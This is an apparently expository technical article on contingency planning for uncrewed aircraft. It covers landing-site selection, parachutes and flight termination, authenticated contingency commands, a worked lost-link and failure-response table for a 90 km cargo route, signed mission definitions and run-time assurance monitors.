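Some light crewed aircraft can already land themselves if the pilot is incapacitated. Choosing a landing site after an engine failure is harder, because the aircraft can't climb away and try again. Tekaslan and Atkins built a planner for this case and tested it on simulated engine failures in a Cessna 182 near Washington, D.C. The planner selects a runway and a glide path that limit time in busy airspace and flight over densely populated areas. Their traffic data came from position broadcasts that aircraft sent on 29 January 2025, and they also used charted helicopter routes and prohibited zones.

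The planner searches step by step through possible turns and descents. Tekaslan and Atkins compared it with a simpler method that joins straight lines and circular arcs. In 1,000 cases where they counted only airspace risk, the search found no path within its limit 18 times and the simpler method failed 7 times, but never in the same case. The two paths differed in risk by more than 2 per cent in 716 cases, and the search's path was safer in 621 of these. In another 1,000 cases, they also counted risk to people on the ground. Both methods found a path in 963 of these, and the search's path had the lower combined risk in 697.

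The search took an average of 2.9 seconds on a laptop when it considered only airspace risk. The cargo aircraft would lose about 10 metres of height in that time, which is an acceptable loss. A bigger concern is that the test assumed at least one site was always within reach and the wind was steady and known. The search also tended to fail near the edge of gliding range, where an aircraft with only 600 metres of height will often be. It therefore seems sensible to keep the simpler method as a fallback, as Tekaslan and Atkins do.

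A multirotor that still has power can search for a landing spot directly below. Older systems searched for a marker on a prepared pad, while newer ones assess unmarked ground. *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (2025) describes a system that uses a single downward camera. A neural network sorts each pixel into a category such as grass, pavement, car or person, and the software gives each category a risk score. It keeps the highest score recorded at each point, so a road still counts as risky after a car has driven off. The software then widens the risky areas and picks a nearby low-risk point. The aircraft descends only while that point stays steady in the image.

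The developers tested the system by simulating a drone flying over real aerial video of four urban scenes, with 100 trials for each scene and set-up. A landing counted as a success if no high-risk pixel lay within half a metre of the chosen point. The system succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent of trials, against 45 to 86 per cent for random landing points. In the hardest scene, which had many moving pedestrians, it succeeded in 90 per cent of trials, but in 20 per cent a hazard was less than a metre from the landing point. The success rate is weak evidence of safety for larger aircraft, because a drone more than a metre wide could hit someone in a trial that counted as a success.

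The developers also used the same kind of network to judge the results, which could have hidden its mistakes. They checked this with one hand-labelled video, and both methods gave a success rate of 98 per cent. They have not yet flown the system on a real drone.

*Evidence-Based Landing Site Selection and Vison-Based Landing for UAVs in Unstructured Environments* (2026) deals with the size problem more directly, using software that rejects any area smaller than the drone's minimum landing radius, however good it looks. The software also gathers evidence on slope, flatness and obstacles over many video frames, so one bad frame has little effect. The researchers tested it in a laboratory and in simulation.

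Flat ground can be a bad place to land, such as a school playground at break time. In *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave satellite images, map data and details such as the time of day to language models that can process images. In the main test, a model sorted four possible sites into suitable, unsuitable and other. People had already marked the best and worst sites in each of 200 sets.

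The model classified both sites correctly in 68 per cent of the sets from Potsdam and 67 per cent of those from Nanjing. It called the best site unsuitable or the worst one suitable in 11 per cent of the Potsdam sets and 8 per cent of the Nanjing sets. Without the map data, the rates of correct classification fell to 40 and 44 per cent. Hua and colleagues add that the error rate drops to 5 per cent if they leave out 80 "edge cases" with subtle clues about timing or context. But those cases make up 40 per cent of the test, and such clues were the reason for using a language model.

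Training data are another weak point. *Synthetic-to-Real Pipeline for Safe Landing Zone Detection* (2026) reports that labelled aerial images are scarce because collecting them is expensive, complicated and legally restricted. It fine-tunes its model on synthetic images alone. Anyone using such a model has to show that it also works on the real ground along the route.

For now, these systems look more useful for narrowing an approved list than for finding new sites in flight. Before take-off, a language model can suggest sites and a person can check them. During the flight, a camera can show that somebody is standing on a listed site, which rules it out. The aircraft then needs enough height and fuel to reach a second listed site.

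### Controlled descent and ditching

If no prepared site is within reach, the aircraft can still come down under control. To do this, an aeroplane needs flying speed and working control surfaces. A multirotor needs enough thrust to limit its rate of descent, even if it can stay level. In August 2023, a propeller blade came off a VA-1X, an electric aircraft that a remote pilot was testing 30 feet (9 metres) above Cotswold Airport in England. The AAIB found that the imbalance broke a pylon and damaged wiring, so the aircraft also lost thrust from two other motors. The flight control system kept the aircraft level, but it descended too fast and hit the ground.

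If a multirotor's remaining motors can carry only 80 per cent of its weight, it accelerates downwards at a fifth of g, and its landing speed increases with the height it falls from. From 100 metres, ignoring air resistance, it lands at about 20 m/s, or 71 km/h.

Extra motors help, but how much depends on whether they fail independently. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's 2023 accident report, *Final Report No. 2390*, compares drones with four and six propulsion units. It assumes that each unit fails once in 1,600 hours, that a four-motor drone crashes after one failure and that a six-motor drone crashes after two. That gives a crash about every 400 hours for four motors and every 85,000 hours for six. The calculation treats failures as independent, but designers can't always assume this. On the VA-1X, one broken blade disabled motors elsewhere on the aircraft.

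Ditching usually endangers fewer bystanders than coming down on land, because there are usually fewer people on the water. In 2009, the crew of US Airways Flight 1549 landed on the Hudson River after losing thrust in both engines at low altitude. Planners can worry less about whether an uncrewed aircraft survives ditching, but they still have to know about boats and swimmers.

### Parachutes and flight termination

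A parachute helps when the aircraft can no longer fly under control, but the descent cannot be steered. A drone descending at 5 m/s takes 20 seconds to come down from 100 metres, and an 8 m/s wind carries it 160 metres sideways in that time. The area that has to be clear is therefore downwind of the release point and may be some distance from it.

The best-documented failure happened in Zurich on 9 May 2019. A Matternet M2, a quadcopter with a maximum weight of 13.2 kg, had delivered blood samples for Swiss Post and was flying back empty. About a minute after take-off it began to vibrate, and the readings of two motion sensors drifted apart. When the difference passed a limit, the software triggered flight termination, which released the parachute and stopped the motors. A sharp edge at the attachment point cut the parachute line, and the drone fell about 100 metres into a wood where children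 were playing. Two kindergarten teachers saw the crash from about 50 metres away. The STSB reports no injuries, but nobody nearby had heard the warning signal. According to its report, the drone hit the ground two seconds after the trigger, but a free fall from 100 metres takes about 4.5 seconds, so the height or the timing must be inaccurate.

The drone would still have been dangerous with a working parachute. The STSB calculated that it would have hit the ground with up to 165 joules of energy with a full load and about 118 joules with no load. Many authorities had used 80 joules as the limit for fatal injury, and US rules from 2021 set limits of about 15 and 34 joules for flights over people, depending on the restrictions. The parachute was worth having because it would have removed about 99 per cent of the energy of an unbraked fall, but the operator still had to consider what was below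 the drone.

In an earlier accident, on 25 January 2019, another M2 may have ended its flight too soon. It lost its GPS signal, stopped its motors and released its parachute. IPC's *Swiss Post to resume drone flights for medical services* (2019) says that the drone's safety mechanisms had "worked flawlessly". But the STSB later concluded that the drone's attitude had still been stable, so a landing under power would have been possible in principle, either automatically or with a pilot flying by sight. In both accidents the flight director, who supervised from the ground, had no chance to intervene before the software ended the flight. The STSB recommended that the aircraft attempt a controlled end to the flight before releasing its parachute.

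Both accounts can be right, because the parachute system worked as its designers intended, but they had linked a lost position signal directly to one of the most drastic responses. A milder sequence would hold the aircraft level, try to restore the position estimate and then land under power, using the parachute only if the aircraft lost control. But each step takes time, and a drone that is already losing control may become too low or too unstable for a parachute to open properly. The definition should therefore give a minimum height and a maximum tilt at which the aircraft stops trying the milder responses.

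Testing gives some evidence of a parachute's reliability, but less than it might seem to. ASTM's parachute standard for small drones, F3322, dates from 2018, and its *Standard Specification for Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Parachutes* gives F3322-24a as the active edition. According to the parachute seller Fruity Chutes, the standard requires at least 45 flights for a multirotor, with five successes in a row in each of nine scenarios. Unmanned Systems Technology (2024) reports that one parachute for two DJI models completed 45 successful tests.

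If a parachute works 45 times out of 45, statistics can exclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only a failure rate above about 6.4 per cent:

1 − 0.05^(1/45) ≈ 0.064

A parachute that fails once in every 16 releases would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 45 tests, but one that fails once in every 50 would have about a 40 per cent chance. In a single scenario, which requires five successes, even a parachute that fails 45 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing. The manufacturer may also repeat a series after a failure, so a pass doesn't prove that every attempt worked. The tests are good at exposing gross design errors, and they come with requirements on strength and materials, but they can't establish the failure rate that an airline would expect of a critical system.

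Design reviews can also miss weaknesses. F3322 already required that sharp edges not cut the parachute line, but the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation (FOCA) acknowledged, in a reply published by the STSB, that both it and Matternet had overlooked this weakness in the Zurich case. Matternet told IEEE Spectrum that this was the first time the vehicle's parachute system had failed (*Swiss Post suspends drone delivery service after second crash*). The company then added a second line, protected both lines against abrasion and fitted a louder siren. FOCA lists the recommendation on impact energy as implemented.

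Termination without a parachute makes sense only over reliably empty ground, or where continuing the flight would be worse. The system can fail to activate, as the Airspeeder's kill switch did, or activate when the aircraft could still have landed. Making it more sensitive makes the first failure less likely and the second more likely. An operator over a town may accept a few more missed activations to have fewer needless ones, while an operator on an empty test range would probably choose the opposite.

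### Contingency commands

Most of these responses start automatically, but a person can also start one with a contingency command. Matternet's flight director could command the drone to land on the spot, hold, resume the mission or return to the start. These four commands were the only ways to intervene, because nobody could fly the drone by hand beyond visual range.

Keeping the list that short makes it easier for a person under pressure to pick the right command, and for engineers to test what happens if two commands arrive together. Four commands make 6 pairs, or 30 combinations to test over five phases of flight, while 12 commands make 66 pairs, or 330 combinations. The National Academies' *Advancing Aerial Mobility* (2020), a US study of new forms of air transport, also favours turning established emergency procedures into software first, since engineers can check fixed procedures thoroughly.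 When no procedure fits, the study says, adapting in flight does not guarantee a correct response but gives a better chance of one than shutting down. A short list will not cover every situation, so the pilot needs some other way to act where the radio link and the aircraft allow it.

On the cargo aircraft, only the remote pilot in command and perhaps one named deputy should be able to send these commands. An air traffic controller would speak to the pilot. The AI function should have no access to the list, because a faulty function could otherwise cancel the response to its own fault.

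The aircraft also has to check that a command is genuine. The National Academies name attacks on data links as one of the main threats, and call for several different links and for cryptography that can prove where data came from. In a common method, the ground station and the aircraft share a secret key. The station uses the key, the command and a running number to calculate a short code, which it sends with the command. The aircraft repeats the calculation and rejects the command if the codes differ or the number is old. The running number stops an attacker from recording a genuine "land" command and sending it again later.

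The aircraft then has to report back, preferably in stages: received, accepted, started and complete. The Airspeeder's kill switch was one-way, so it couldn't report anything. At Docklands, a message saying that no aircraft had received the first loiter command might have saved a few seconds. If no report arrives, the pilot can't tell whether the command or the reply was lost and will probably send the command again, so repeating it must do no harm. "Hold at 100 metres" is safe to send twice, but sending "descend by 50 metres" twice could make the aircraft descend 100 metres.

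*Onboard Safetycrouch* (Melton, 2025), written for the US drone company DroneUp, describes how such a command can work. In the response, which DroneUp calls a "safety crouch", the drone stops where it is and drops to a height the operator set beforehand. The mission stays paused until the drone has climbed back to its earlier height, and can then resume. The design uses "paused" for the mission and "hold" for the aircraft, which avoids the ambiguity of "halt" alone.

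The software treats the crouch as a series of defined states, each with a short list of permitted commands. If the pilot sends a forbidden command, such as an order to fly to another point, the software aborts both the crouch and the mission, because the drone would need a new route. An error leads to a separate state, where the software may try again or ask the user, depending on the fault. Melton chose this structure partly because it makes the current state easy to read and the order of steps easy to enforce. The document contains a design decision and no flight results, so it is evidence of how an operator thinks about the problem but not of how well the crouch works. The crouch would also be useless on the cargo aircraft, which can't stop in the air.

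If a forbidden command from the pilot aborts the approved plan, the pilot keeps final authority, but the aircraft is left without an approved plan. The aircraft could instead refuse the command, tell the pilot why and continue the plan. Refusing seems better if the pilot pressed the wrong button, but worse if the pilot has seen a crane beside the drone. Whichever response the operator chooses, the safe-state definition has to specify what the aircraft does next.

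Permitted commands can also conflict. The simplest rule, following the latest command, can cancel a diversion the aircraft needs. Suppose low fuel has just triggered a diversion on the cargo aircraft, and the pilot, who has not yet seen the fuel figure, sends "hold". The aircraft then circles until it can no longer reach the alternate. But if automatic responses always override the pilot, the aircraft may divert to an alternate that the pilot knows has closed.

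A workable compromise is to let the pilot choose freely among the responses that the aircraft can still complete. If the pilot ordered a hold without enough fuel for it, for example, the aircraft would reject the command, report the fuel shortage and offer the remaining options. "Resume" would work only after the original problem was gone. Only one ground station would have control at a time, so that two pilots couldn't send conflicting commands. Because flight termination can't be undone, the pilot should have to confirm it separately, and the aircraft should ignore all other commands once termination has started.

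## Writing the definition for one mission

A rule such as "low fuel overrides a hold" helps only if someone has settled the rule, and how much fuel counts as low, before take-off. The safe-state definition collects these rules for one flight. Choosing the numbers is most of the work, and the cargo mission needs a few more of them.

On the 90 km route, the radio gap runs from 30 km to 48 km after departure, and the aircraft takes six minutes to cross it in still air. The alternate airfield lies beside the route at the 70 km point. The aircraft burns 20 kg of fuel an hour in cruise and 12 kg an hour while circling. The planners allow for a headwind or tailwind of up to 10 m/s.

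### Phases, failures and responses

The planners start by dividing the flight into phases. DO-400, guidance on lost link from the US standards body RTCA, uses eight: before the flight, taxi, take-off, climb-out, transit, arrival and approach, landing, and after the flight. DO-400 is not binding, and Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS* notes that the US aviation regulator, the FAA, must formally consider it before it becomes official. A new phase is useful wherever the right response changes. On this route, the cruise becomes three phases because the remote pilot can intervene before and after the radio gap but not inside it.

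Next, the planners list the credible failures in each phase. *Architectural Design of a Safe Mission Manager for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Usach, Vila and colleagues, 2018) covers five: lost link, poor satellite positioning, loss of control, conflicting traffic and leaving the permitted area. The cargo mission adds engine failure, failure of the AI function, low fuel and a blocked runway. Nine failures in six phases make 54 cases, which is manageable because many need the same response. But pairs of failures add another 216 cases, because nine failures can form 36 pairs in each phase.

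Writing 216 separate responses is impractical, so the planners can concentrate on pairs with a common cause, such as an electrical fault that disables both the radio and the AI function, and on conditions that last a long time. The radio gap covers a fifth of the route, so about one in five failures that occur at random in cruise will begin inside it, where the pilot cannot help.

Each failure then needs a first response and a backup. The problem that stops the first response must not also stop the backup. If an aircraft cannot return because it has lost its position estimate, a diversion that needs the same estimate will fail too. The backup must also still be possible when the aircraft abandons the first response, so every response needs a time limit as well as an endpoint.

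The entry condition states what has to be true, and for how long, before a response starts, and it can depend on what the aircraft is doing. An archived DroneUp manual describes a drone that lowers parcels on a winch. If the drone loses contact with the company's server, it waits 45 seconds, then returns home if the winch is locked. Otherwise it waits another 30 seconds for the delivery to finish, then tries to pull in the line. If the winch is still not locked 105 seconds after contact was lost, the drone lets the line out and starts its return anyway. The remote pilot has to know both the 45-second and 105-second return times.

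### The assumptions behind the numbers

A fuel load that covers the planned flight and a reserve may not cover the responses. The planners should add up the longest chain of responses that the definition allows. On this route the aircraft might circle for 15 minutes before the gap, circle for another 15 at the destination, abandon one landing and then divert to the alternate. In the strongest permitted headwind, its ground speed is 40 m/s:

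fuel at take-off = 2 (climb) + 12.5 (route) + 6 (two holds) + 1.3 (abandoned landing) + 2.8 (diversion) + 6 (reserve) = 30.6 kg

The planners load 32 kg, although the planned flight and the reserve would need only 20.5 kg. By the same method, an aircraft holding at 28 km needs 21.7 kg for everything that might follow, so it has to leave the hold when 22 kg remains, even if its 15 minutes are not up. A fuel limit is safer than a time limit alone because it still works if the aircraft arrives with less fuel than planned.

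The definition has to record the other assumptions too, each with a figure and the time of the last check:

- **Weather:** wind along the route of no more than 10 m/s, and conditions at both airfields and the alternate that allow an automatic landing.
- **Mass:** a maximum take-off mass. Stall speed rises with the square root of mass, so an aircraft 10 per cent heavier than planned stalls at 31.5 m/s instead of 30.
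- **Traffic:** expected helicopters, gliders and closures along the route.
- **Population:** who is likely to be on or near each landing site at that hour. A village fair on the mown field rules it out for the day.
- **Radio coverage:** the edges of the gap at the height the aircraft will fly. Hills block more of the signal lower down, so a response that descends to 300 metres may lengthen the gap.

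Coverage can also fail right beside the ground station. In October 2016, a Lockheed Martin Stalker drone climbed to about 300 feet above its operator in Victoria, Australia, and entered a blind spot directly over the antenna. sUAS News' *Collision with terrain involving Lockheed Martin Stalker XE VTOL UAS* reports that it hovered there for a few minutes before the operator sent an abort command and only then noticed that the link was down. A command sent while the link is down should carry an expiry time, so that the aircraft does not obey it after the situation has changed.

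The definition expires when its expiry date passes, when one of its assumptions fails, or when somebody changes the aircraft's software or maps. If it expires before take-off, the aircraft stays on the ground. If it expires in flight, it is still the only definition anybody has checked, so expiry should be a trigger for the aircraft to take the shortest approved way to an endpoint and start nothing new.

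### The radio gap

In *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues describe losing the link as a timeline that begins when the signal degrades. After a set "decision time", the aircraft declares lost link and changes its transponder code to 7400 to alert air traffic controllers. It usually continues on its route for a while so that they can move other traffic, and then follows its lost-link procedure.

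A 2020 working paper presented to a panel of the UN aviation agency ICAO set the default decision time at 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles (56 km) of the departure or arrival airport, and at four minutes elsewhere. Every point on the cargo route lies within 56 km of one of the airfields, so the 30-second figure would apply throughout. The aircraft would declare lost link 1.5 km into the gap on every flight, and if it then diverted, it would not deliver its cargo.

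A longer decision time for the whole route would stop these false declarations but also delay the response to a real failure elsewhere. It is better to make an exception only for the gap between 30 and 48 km. There, the aircraft records the loss and keeps to the last route that the pilot accepted. It declares lost link only if the signal is still missing 30 seconds after it passes the 48 km point or nine minutes after it enters the gap. The nine-minute limit is a precaution against a wrong position estimate. Crossing takes seven and a half minutes in the strongest permitted headwind, so this limit should not cause a false declaration.

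As a result, if the radio breaks just after the aircraft enters the gap, nobody will know for at least five minutes, even with the strongest permitted tailwind. The delay is acceptable only because the aircraft would fly the same route in either case. For the same reason, the aircraft should enter the gap only if the link works at the boundary, the pilot has recently confirmed that the alternate is open, and at least 22 kg of fuel remains.

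Treating the gap as lost link would also change how the cargo aircraft responds to other problems. In the policy that Usach and colleagues modelled, lost link counts as a contingency and any second contingency ends the flight, so a traffic alert during the gap would bring down a healthy aircraft. Usach and colleagues wrote the policy as a demonstration and point out that designers can add states for combined failures. It is simpler to define the gap as a phase rather than a failure, because the traffic alert is then the only contingency.

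### The finished table

| Phase | Trigger | First response | Next response | Endpoint | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off roll | Any alarm below decision speed | Cut the motor and brake | Steer onto the grass if the runway runs out | Stopped on the ground | 15 seconds |
| Climb | Engine stops | Land in a listed field roughly ahead | Descend under control, away from buildings | On the ground | 1 minute from 200 m |
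| Cruise before the gap | No link for 30 seconds, or alternate not confirmed open | Continue to 28 km and circle | Return and land automatically | Stopped at the departure airfield, or problem solved | 15 minutes of circling, or until 22 kg of fuel remains |
| Radio gap | Link drops where expected | Follow the last accepted route; the AI function cannot change it | Declare lost link | Link restored and confirmed by the pilot | 30 seconds past 48 km, or 9 minutes after entry |
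| Radio gap | Traffic on a collision course | Avoid it, then rejoin the route | Fly directly to the 48 km point | Back on the route | 2 minutes |
| Cruise after the gap | Lost link declared | Continue and land automatically at the destination | Land at the alternate | Stopped on a runway | 18 minutes to the destination |
| Any cruise phase | AI function fails or leaves its limits | Disconnect it and follow the last accepted route | Return or divert, if the pilot selects it | Planned landing | Until landing |
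| Any cruise phase | Engine stops | Glide to a listed site within range | Descend under control to open ground away from the town | On the ground | 3 minutes from 600 m |
| Any cruise phase | No satellite position for 10 seconds | Continue using motion sensors | Descend over listed empty ground | Position restored, or on the ground | Until the possible error reaches 500 m |
| Any cruise phase | Too little fuel for destination, alternate and reserve | Land at the nearest open airfield | Land at a listed site while the engine still runs | Stopped on the ground | Before fuel falls below the 6 kg reserve |
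| Approach | Runway blocked or landing aid fails | Climb away and circle | Divert | Stopped at the alternate | 15 minutes, or until 11 kg of fuel remains |
| Any airborne phase | Aircraft about to leave its permitted airspace and no other response works | Terminate the flight | None | On the ground inside the cleared buffer | Immediate |

The row for lost link after the gap is the most debatable. At 48 km the destination is 42 km away, so continuing is shorter than returning, and controllers expect the aircraft on that route. But without a link the aircraft cannot receive a message that the runway is blocked. Controllers would have to keep the runway clear once they see code 7400.

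A predictable lost-link route is not always a good one. Sakakeeny and colleagues simulated 99 arrivals by an uncrewed Cessna 208B at Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas, among some 4,700 recorded flights from one day in January 2022. For each arrival, they counted the other aircraft that came within 3 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Flights from Shreveport came that close to a median of five aircraft on their normal route and six on the lost-link route that DO-400 prescribes, which led straight over Dallas-Fort Worth International. A detour around the busy airspace reduced the median to three.

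The recorded aircraft could not react to the simulated ones, so these counts measure the traffic that controllers would have to move, not the collisions that would follow. They also cover only one busy morning. Even so, the number of aircraft met on a single route could range from zero to eight depending on the flight, so planners should test a lost-link route at several times of day instead of copying it from a general rule.

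### What stays fixed and what the aircraft may choose

The table leaves a few decisions open, such as which listed site to glide to. Usach and colleagues propose separating fixed decisions from open ones with two limits. When the aircraft crosses the soft limit, a component called the Contingency Manager selects a response milder than flight termination. When it crosses the hard limit, a separate Safety Monitor terminates the flight. The developer fixes the termination conditions in the software so that engineers can test them thoroughly.

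The developer also fixes the logic that selects milder responses, because Usach and colleagues think operators can't be expected to specify and verify it. The operator supplies only the details that change from flight to flight, such as landing sites and the routes to them, so a remote pilot can't change which failure makes the aircraft land.

They checked their example policy with NuSMV, a program that explores every state a model can reach. All the properties they had listed held, including that the aircraft can always reach the termination state and never leaves it once there. They assumed perfect fault detection and did not simulate or fly the system. The part of the policy they published also terminates the flight whenever the link drops outside the en-route phase, apparently because they worked out the logic only for the en-route phase. NuSMV did not report this as an error because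 no listed property forbade it. The result is good evidence that the logic is consistent, but it cannot show that the list of properties was complete.

In later work, Usach Molina and Vila Carbó extended the flight plan so that the aircraft can change its route after a contingency, and tried the idea in a prototype (*Reconfigurable Mission Plans for RPAS*, 2020). According to a later review, the changes are mostly meant to regain the link by climbing or by flying back to the last waypoint where the link worked. On the cargo route, flying back would turn the aircraft round at the start of the gap every time, unless the plan made an exception.

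That review, by Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel (2026), in *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management*, asks how much more the aircraft should decide for itself. It compares three kinds of delivery:

- **Offshore wind farms:** the drone follows agreed routes and circles if a turbine is not ready. In the published concept, it has two responses to trouble: return to shore or, as a last resort, crash deliberately into the sea.
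- **Cargo between regional airports:** the drone has a fixed alternate but may meet bad weather, or rescue helicopters at a motorway accident below its route.
- **Humanitarian aid:** the drone may have several drop points and little support from the ground, and nobody may know of an empty area where it could safely crash.

Nagarajan and colleagues derive three requirements from these cases. The system must respond to changes in its surroundings, to changes in the aircraft's performance, and to the loss of a mission goal, such as when a destination is blocked. In each case it must be able to react immediately, for example by avoiding traffic, and to revise the mission, for example by dropping a delivery.

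They found plenty of research on planning routes, handling lost link and landing without an engine, but few systems that combine these functions. They also found little work on automatically deciding which goals to give up. In the closest existing architecture, the pilot still decides. They describe their survey as representative rather than systematic, and they plan flight tests but have not tested anything yet. The missing capability matters much more for an aid flight with five drop points than for the cargo mission, which has one destination. Giving up that destination means diverting, which the table already covers.

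For the cargo mission, the planners should fix the triggers, the limits, the order of responses, the permitted airspace and the list of sites. The aircraft may choose among the listed sites based on wind and height, and the pilot may choose between returning and diverting while both are possible. The planners have to check every option beforehand, including the least favourable.

### A script, a table or a planner

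The simplest way to store the responses is as a fixed script, such as "if the link fails, go home". Engineers can test it completely, and controllers can learn it. But the script doesn't account for fuel, wind or position, so it can send the aircraft home when home is no longer the right place. The two responses in the wind-farm concept amount to such a script, and they suit an aircraft flying over the sea with nowhere else to land.

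A decision table adds those conditions. It is still easy to read, and a program can search it for cases with no response or with conflicting responses. Its main weakness is that it doesn't cover situations nobody thought of. The response also changes abruptly at each threshold. For example, the aircraft might be allowed to keep circling with 22.1 kg of fuel but not with 21.9 kg, even though the fuel gauge may be wrong by more than that 0.2 kg difference.

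An on-board planner compares the options as they stand during the flight. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest ranking plans by the goals they achieve and by the number of landing sites that remain within reach. If the planner may choose only from approved options, testers can cover every combination. For example, three sites, two routes to each and two speeds make 12 combinations. There is no such limit if the planner can invent routes. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (2025) describes a looser restriction for a planner that reasons with a language model. The planner may switch by itself only between strategies of similar estimated probability. Abandoning a clearly leading strategy requires a human, and a separate safety envelope limits what the drones can physically do.

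Even a restricted planner can choose badly. If two landing sites look almost equally good, a fluctuating wind estimate could make it switch between them repeatedly. The gliding cargo aircraft loses about 85 metres of height in each half-turn, so five half-turns would use up nearly all the height it can spare from 600 metres. The planner therefore needs a rule that commits it to a site unless that site becomes unusable. Its choices are also harder for a controller to predict, particularly when the aircraft cannot report them.

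A decision table seems the best basis for this mission, with a small planner for the glide after an engine failure. Only in that case does the best site change from minute to minute with wind and position while there is no time to consult anyone. If the planner does not return a site within a few seconds, the aircraft should glide to the default site that the table lists for that stretch of the route.

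### Keeping the stored definition intact

The table helps only if the aircraft is loaded with the same values. ATSB's *Loss of control involving remotely piloted aircraft Pulse Aerospace Vapor 55* (2017) describes how a wrong entry led to the loss of a 25 kg helicopter near Ballina in New South Wales. Seven minutes into a test flight in September 2016, the helicopter lost its link and headed for its programmed home position, which was about 1,200 km to the north in the Coral Sea. Searchers never found the aircraft.

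The pilot had entered two reference points for a map image and then placed the waypoints on it. One reference point had a northern latitude, the ground station's default, instead of a southern one, so every position taken from the map was wrong. The pilot reported that both they and an observer had checked each waypoint. Another screen showed the planned distance and flight time, which could have revealed the mistake, but the operator's checklist did not include that screen.

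A plausibility check would have saved this helicopter. It could fly for at most 60 minutes, so software could easily have rejected a home position 1,200 km away. A signature would not have helped, because the helicopter carried exactly the file that the pilot had made. The cargo aircraft should therefore test every landing site, hold and route against its range and permitted airspace before it accepts the file.

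Other measures protect against a file that is old, altered or meant for another flight. Version control gives each definition a number and records who changed what. The record should also name the versions of the autopilot software, the maps and the site list that the planners used in their checks, because a new autopilot with a different turn radius can make an old hold unsafe.

The approver then signs the file. Software calculates a short fingerprint of the file's contents and uses the approver's private key to turn the fingerprint into a signature. The aircraft checks the signature with a matching public key. Changing a single digit in a fuel limit changes the fingerprint, so the check fails. The public key cannot create signatures, so someone who steals the aircraft's computer cannot use that key to approve a new file. But an old file still has a valid signature, so the aircraft must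 also reject any definition that has expired or has a lower version number than the one it would replace.

Before take-off, the aircraft sends the ground station the fingerprint of the definition it has loaded, and the ground station compares it with its own. A mismatch must prevent take-off. Otherwise the pilot might select "alternate" while looking at one airfield on the screen, and the aircraft might fly to another. Including the definition's version number in every contingency command gives the same protection in flight.

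The AI function may read the parts of the definition it needs, such as the permitted airspace, but it must not be able to change any of it. Usach and colleagues divide the flight computer into two sealed partitions. One holds the Safety Monitor and flight termination, and the other holds the software that manages the mission, so a fault in the mission software cannot spread to the Safety Monitor or flight termination. On the cargo aircraft, the AI function should have a third partition, with a single outgoing channel for its route proposals.

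A restriction in one program's design is weaker than access rights enforced by the flight computer, because a software update could remove the restriction but would leave the access rights in place. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes a system in which a language model only monitors a drone's mission while the autopilot flies the uploaded waypoints, and no model revises the plan in flight. Its developers attribute this limit to their current implementation, not to the interface, and expect later versions to let a model act during the mission.

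### Changing the definition in flight

Adding a new site changes the definition, but choosing another approved one does not. Suppose the alternate closes when the cargo aircraft is 10 km into its flight, and the operator wants to use a different airfield. Nagarajan and colleagues note that an aircraft needs a programmed holding pattern or hover while it receives new mission segments in flight. The cargo aircraft can use its hold at 28 km, burning 1 kg of fuel every five minutes.

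Meanwhile, the operator prepares the new version on the ground and repeats the pre-flight checks using the aircraft's current fuel, position and wind. Someone with the authority to approve the original, or a deputy on call, signs the new version. The aircraft stores it alongside the old one, verifies the signature and runs its own plausibility checks. If any check fails, the aircraft rejects the file and reports why. Otherwise, it returns the file's fingerprint, and the pilot confirms the change.

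The aircraft then switches to the new version in one step, so it never combines an old fuel limit with a new alternate. It does not switch during a response, and it does not leave the hold for the radio gap until the ground station has received confirmation. If the operator cannot complete the change within the 15 minutes, the old definition still applies and the aircraft returns.

An addition can also be temporary. The open-source autopilot described in Paparazzi UAV's *Mission* accepts extra tasks by radio, puts them in a queue and returns to the loaded flight plan when the queue is empty. This is useful because the original plan stays in place. But each added task would need the same checks and signature as any other change, because a task that sends the aircraft round a storm, for example, might take it out of gliding range of every listed site.

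Sometimes there is no time for any of this, for instance when the pilot learns that a crane now stands on the final approach. The pilot should select an approved response, such as climbing away and circling, if one fits. If none fits and the link works, the pilot has to fly the aircraft directly and report the deviation from the definition afterwards. The ground station should record the pilot's commands but leave the stored file unchanged, so that the aircraft still has an approved definition if the link drops again.

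## How the aircraft detects a problem and switches to the approved response

Once the cargo aircraft has accepted its safe-state definition, it must be able to detect each trigger and start the right response. Run-time assurance uses onboard software that is simple enough to verify for this job. The planners cannot leave it to the remote pilot, who may be out of contact and could not check every output of a learned model.

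### From a proposal to the fallback controller

The AI function proposes an action, a monitor checks it against the limits, and a switch selects which command reaches the aircraft. If the check fails, the switch selects the fallback controller, which flies the approved response.

Suppose the AI function on the cargo aircraft proposes a shortcut to save fuel. The monitor checks whether the shortcut stays inside the permitted airspace, keeps a listed landing site within gliding range and leaves enough fuel to reach the alternate. If the shortcut passes, the pilot can accept it, and the autopilot then follows it. If it fails, the autopilot, which is the fallback controller here, keeps to the last accepted route. The monitor also checks the AI function itself, for instance whether its messages still arrive on time and whether the weather is still within its operational design domain.

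The check should include fuel because a route can be free of obstacles and still leave the aircraft without enough fuel to finish the flight. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that monitors for cars can miss the same kind of problem because they mostly look for collisions and road edges. Its monitor also tests whether a command leaves enough of the vehicle's budget to complete the trip.

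The monitor only has to test whether a given route breaks a limit, which takes a much simpler program than finding a good route, so engineers can verify the monitor even though they cannot verify the AI function. A drop in the AI function's reported confidence can also trigger the switch, but it should not be the only trigger. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, cites evidence that a model's estimate of its own uncertainty gets worse when the data differ from its training data, which is when an independent check matters most.

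Engineers call this pattern the Simplex architecture. *GURU* credits it to a 2001 paper by Sha, but *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) cites a 1998 conference paper in which Sha and three co-authors had already used the name. The 1998 paper was about upgrading control systems safely while they run, an idea that also suits AI. If the monitor and the fallback controller keep the aircraft safe whatever the AI function does, developers can replace the AI model without repeating all the safety work.

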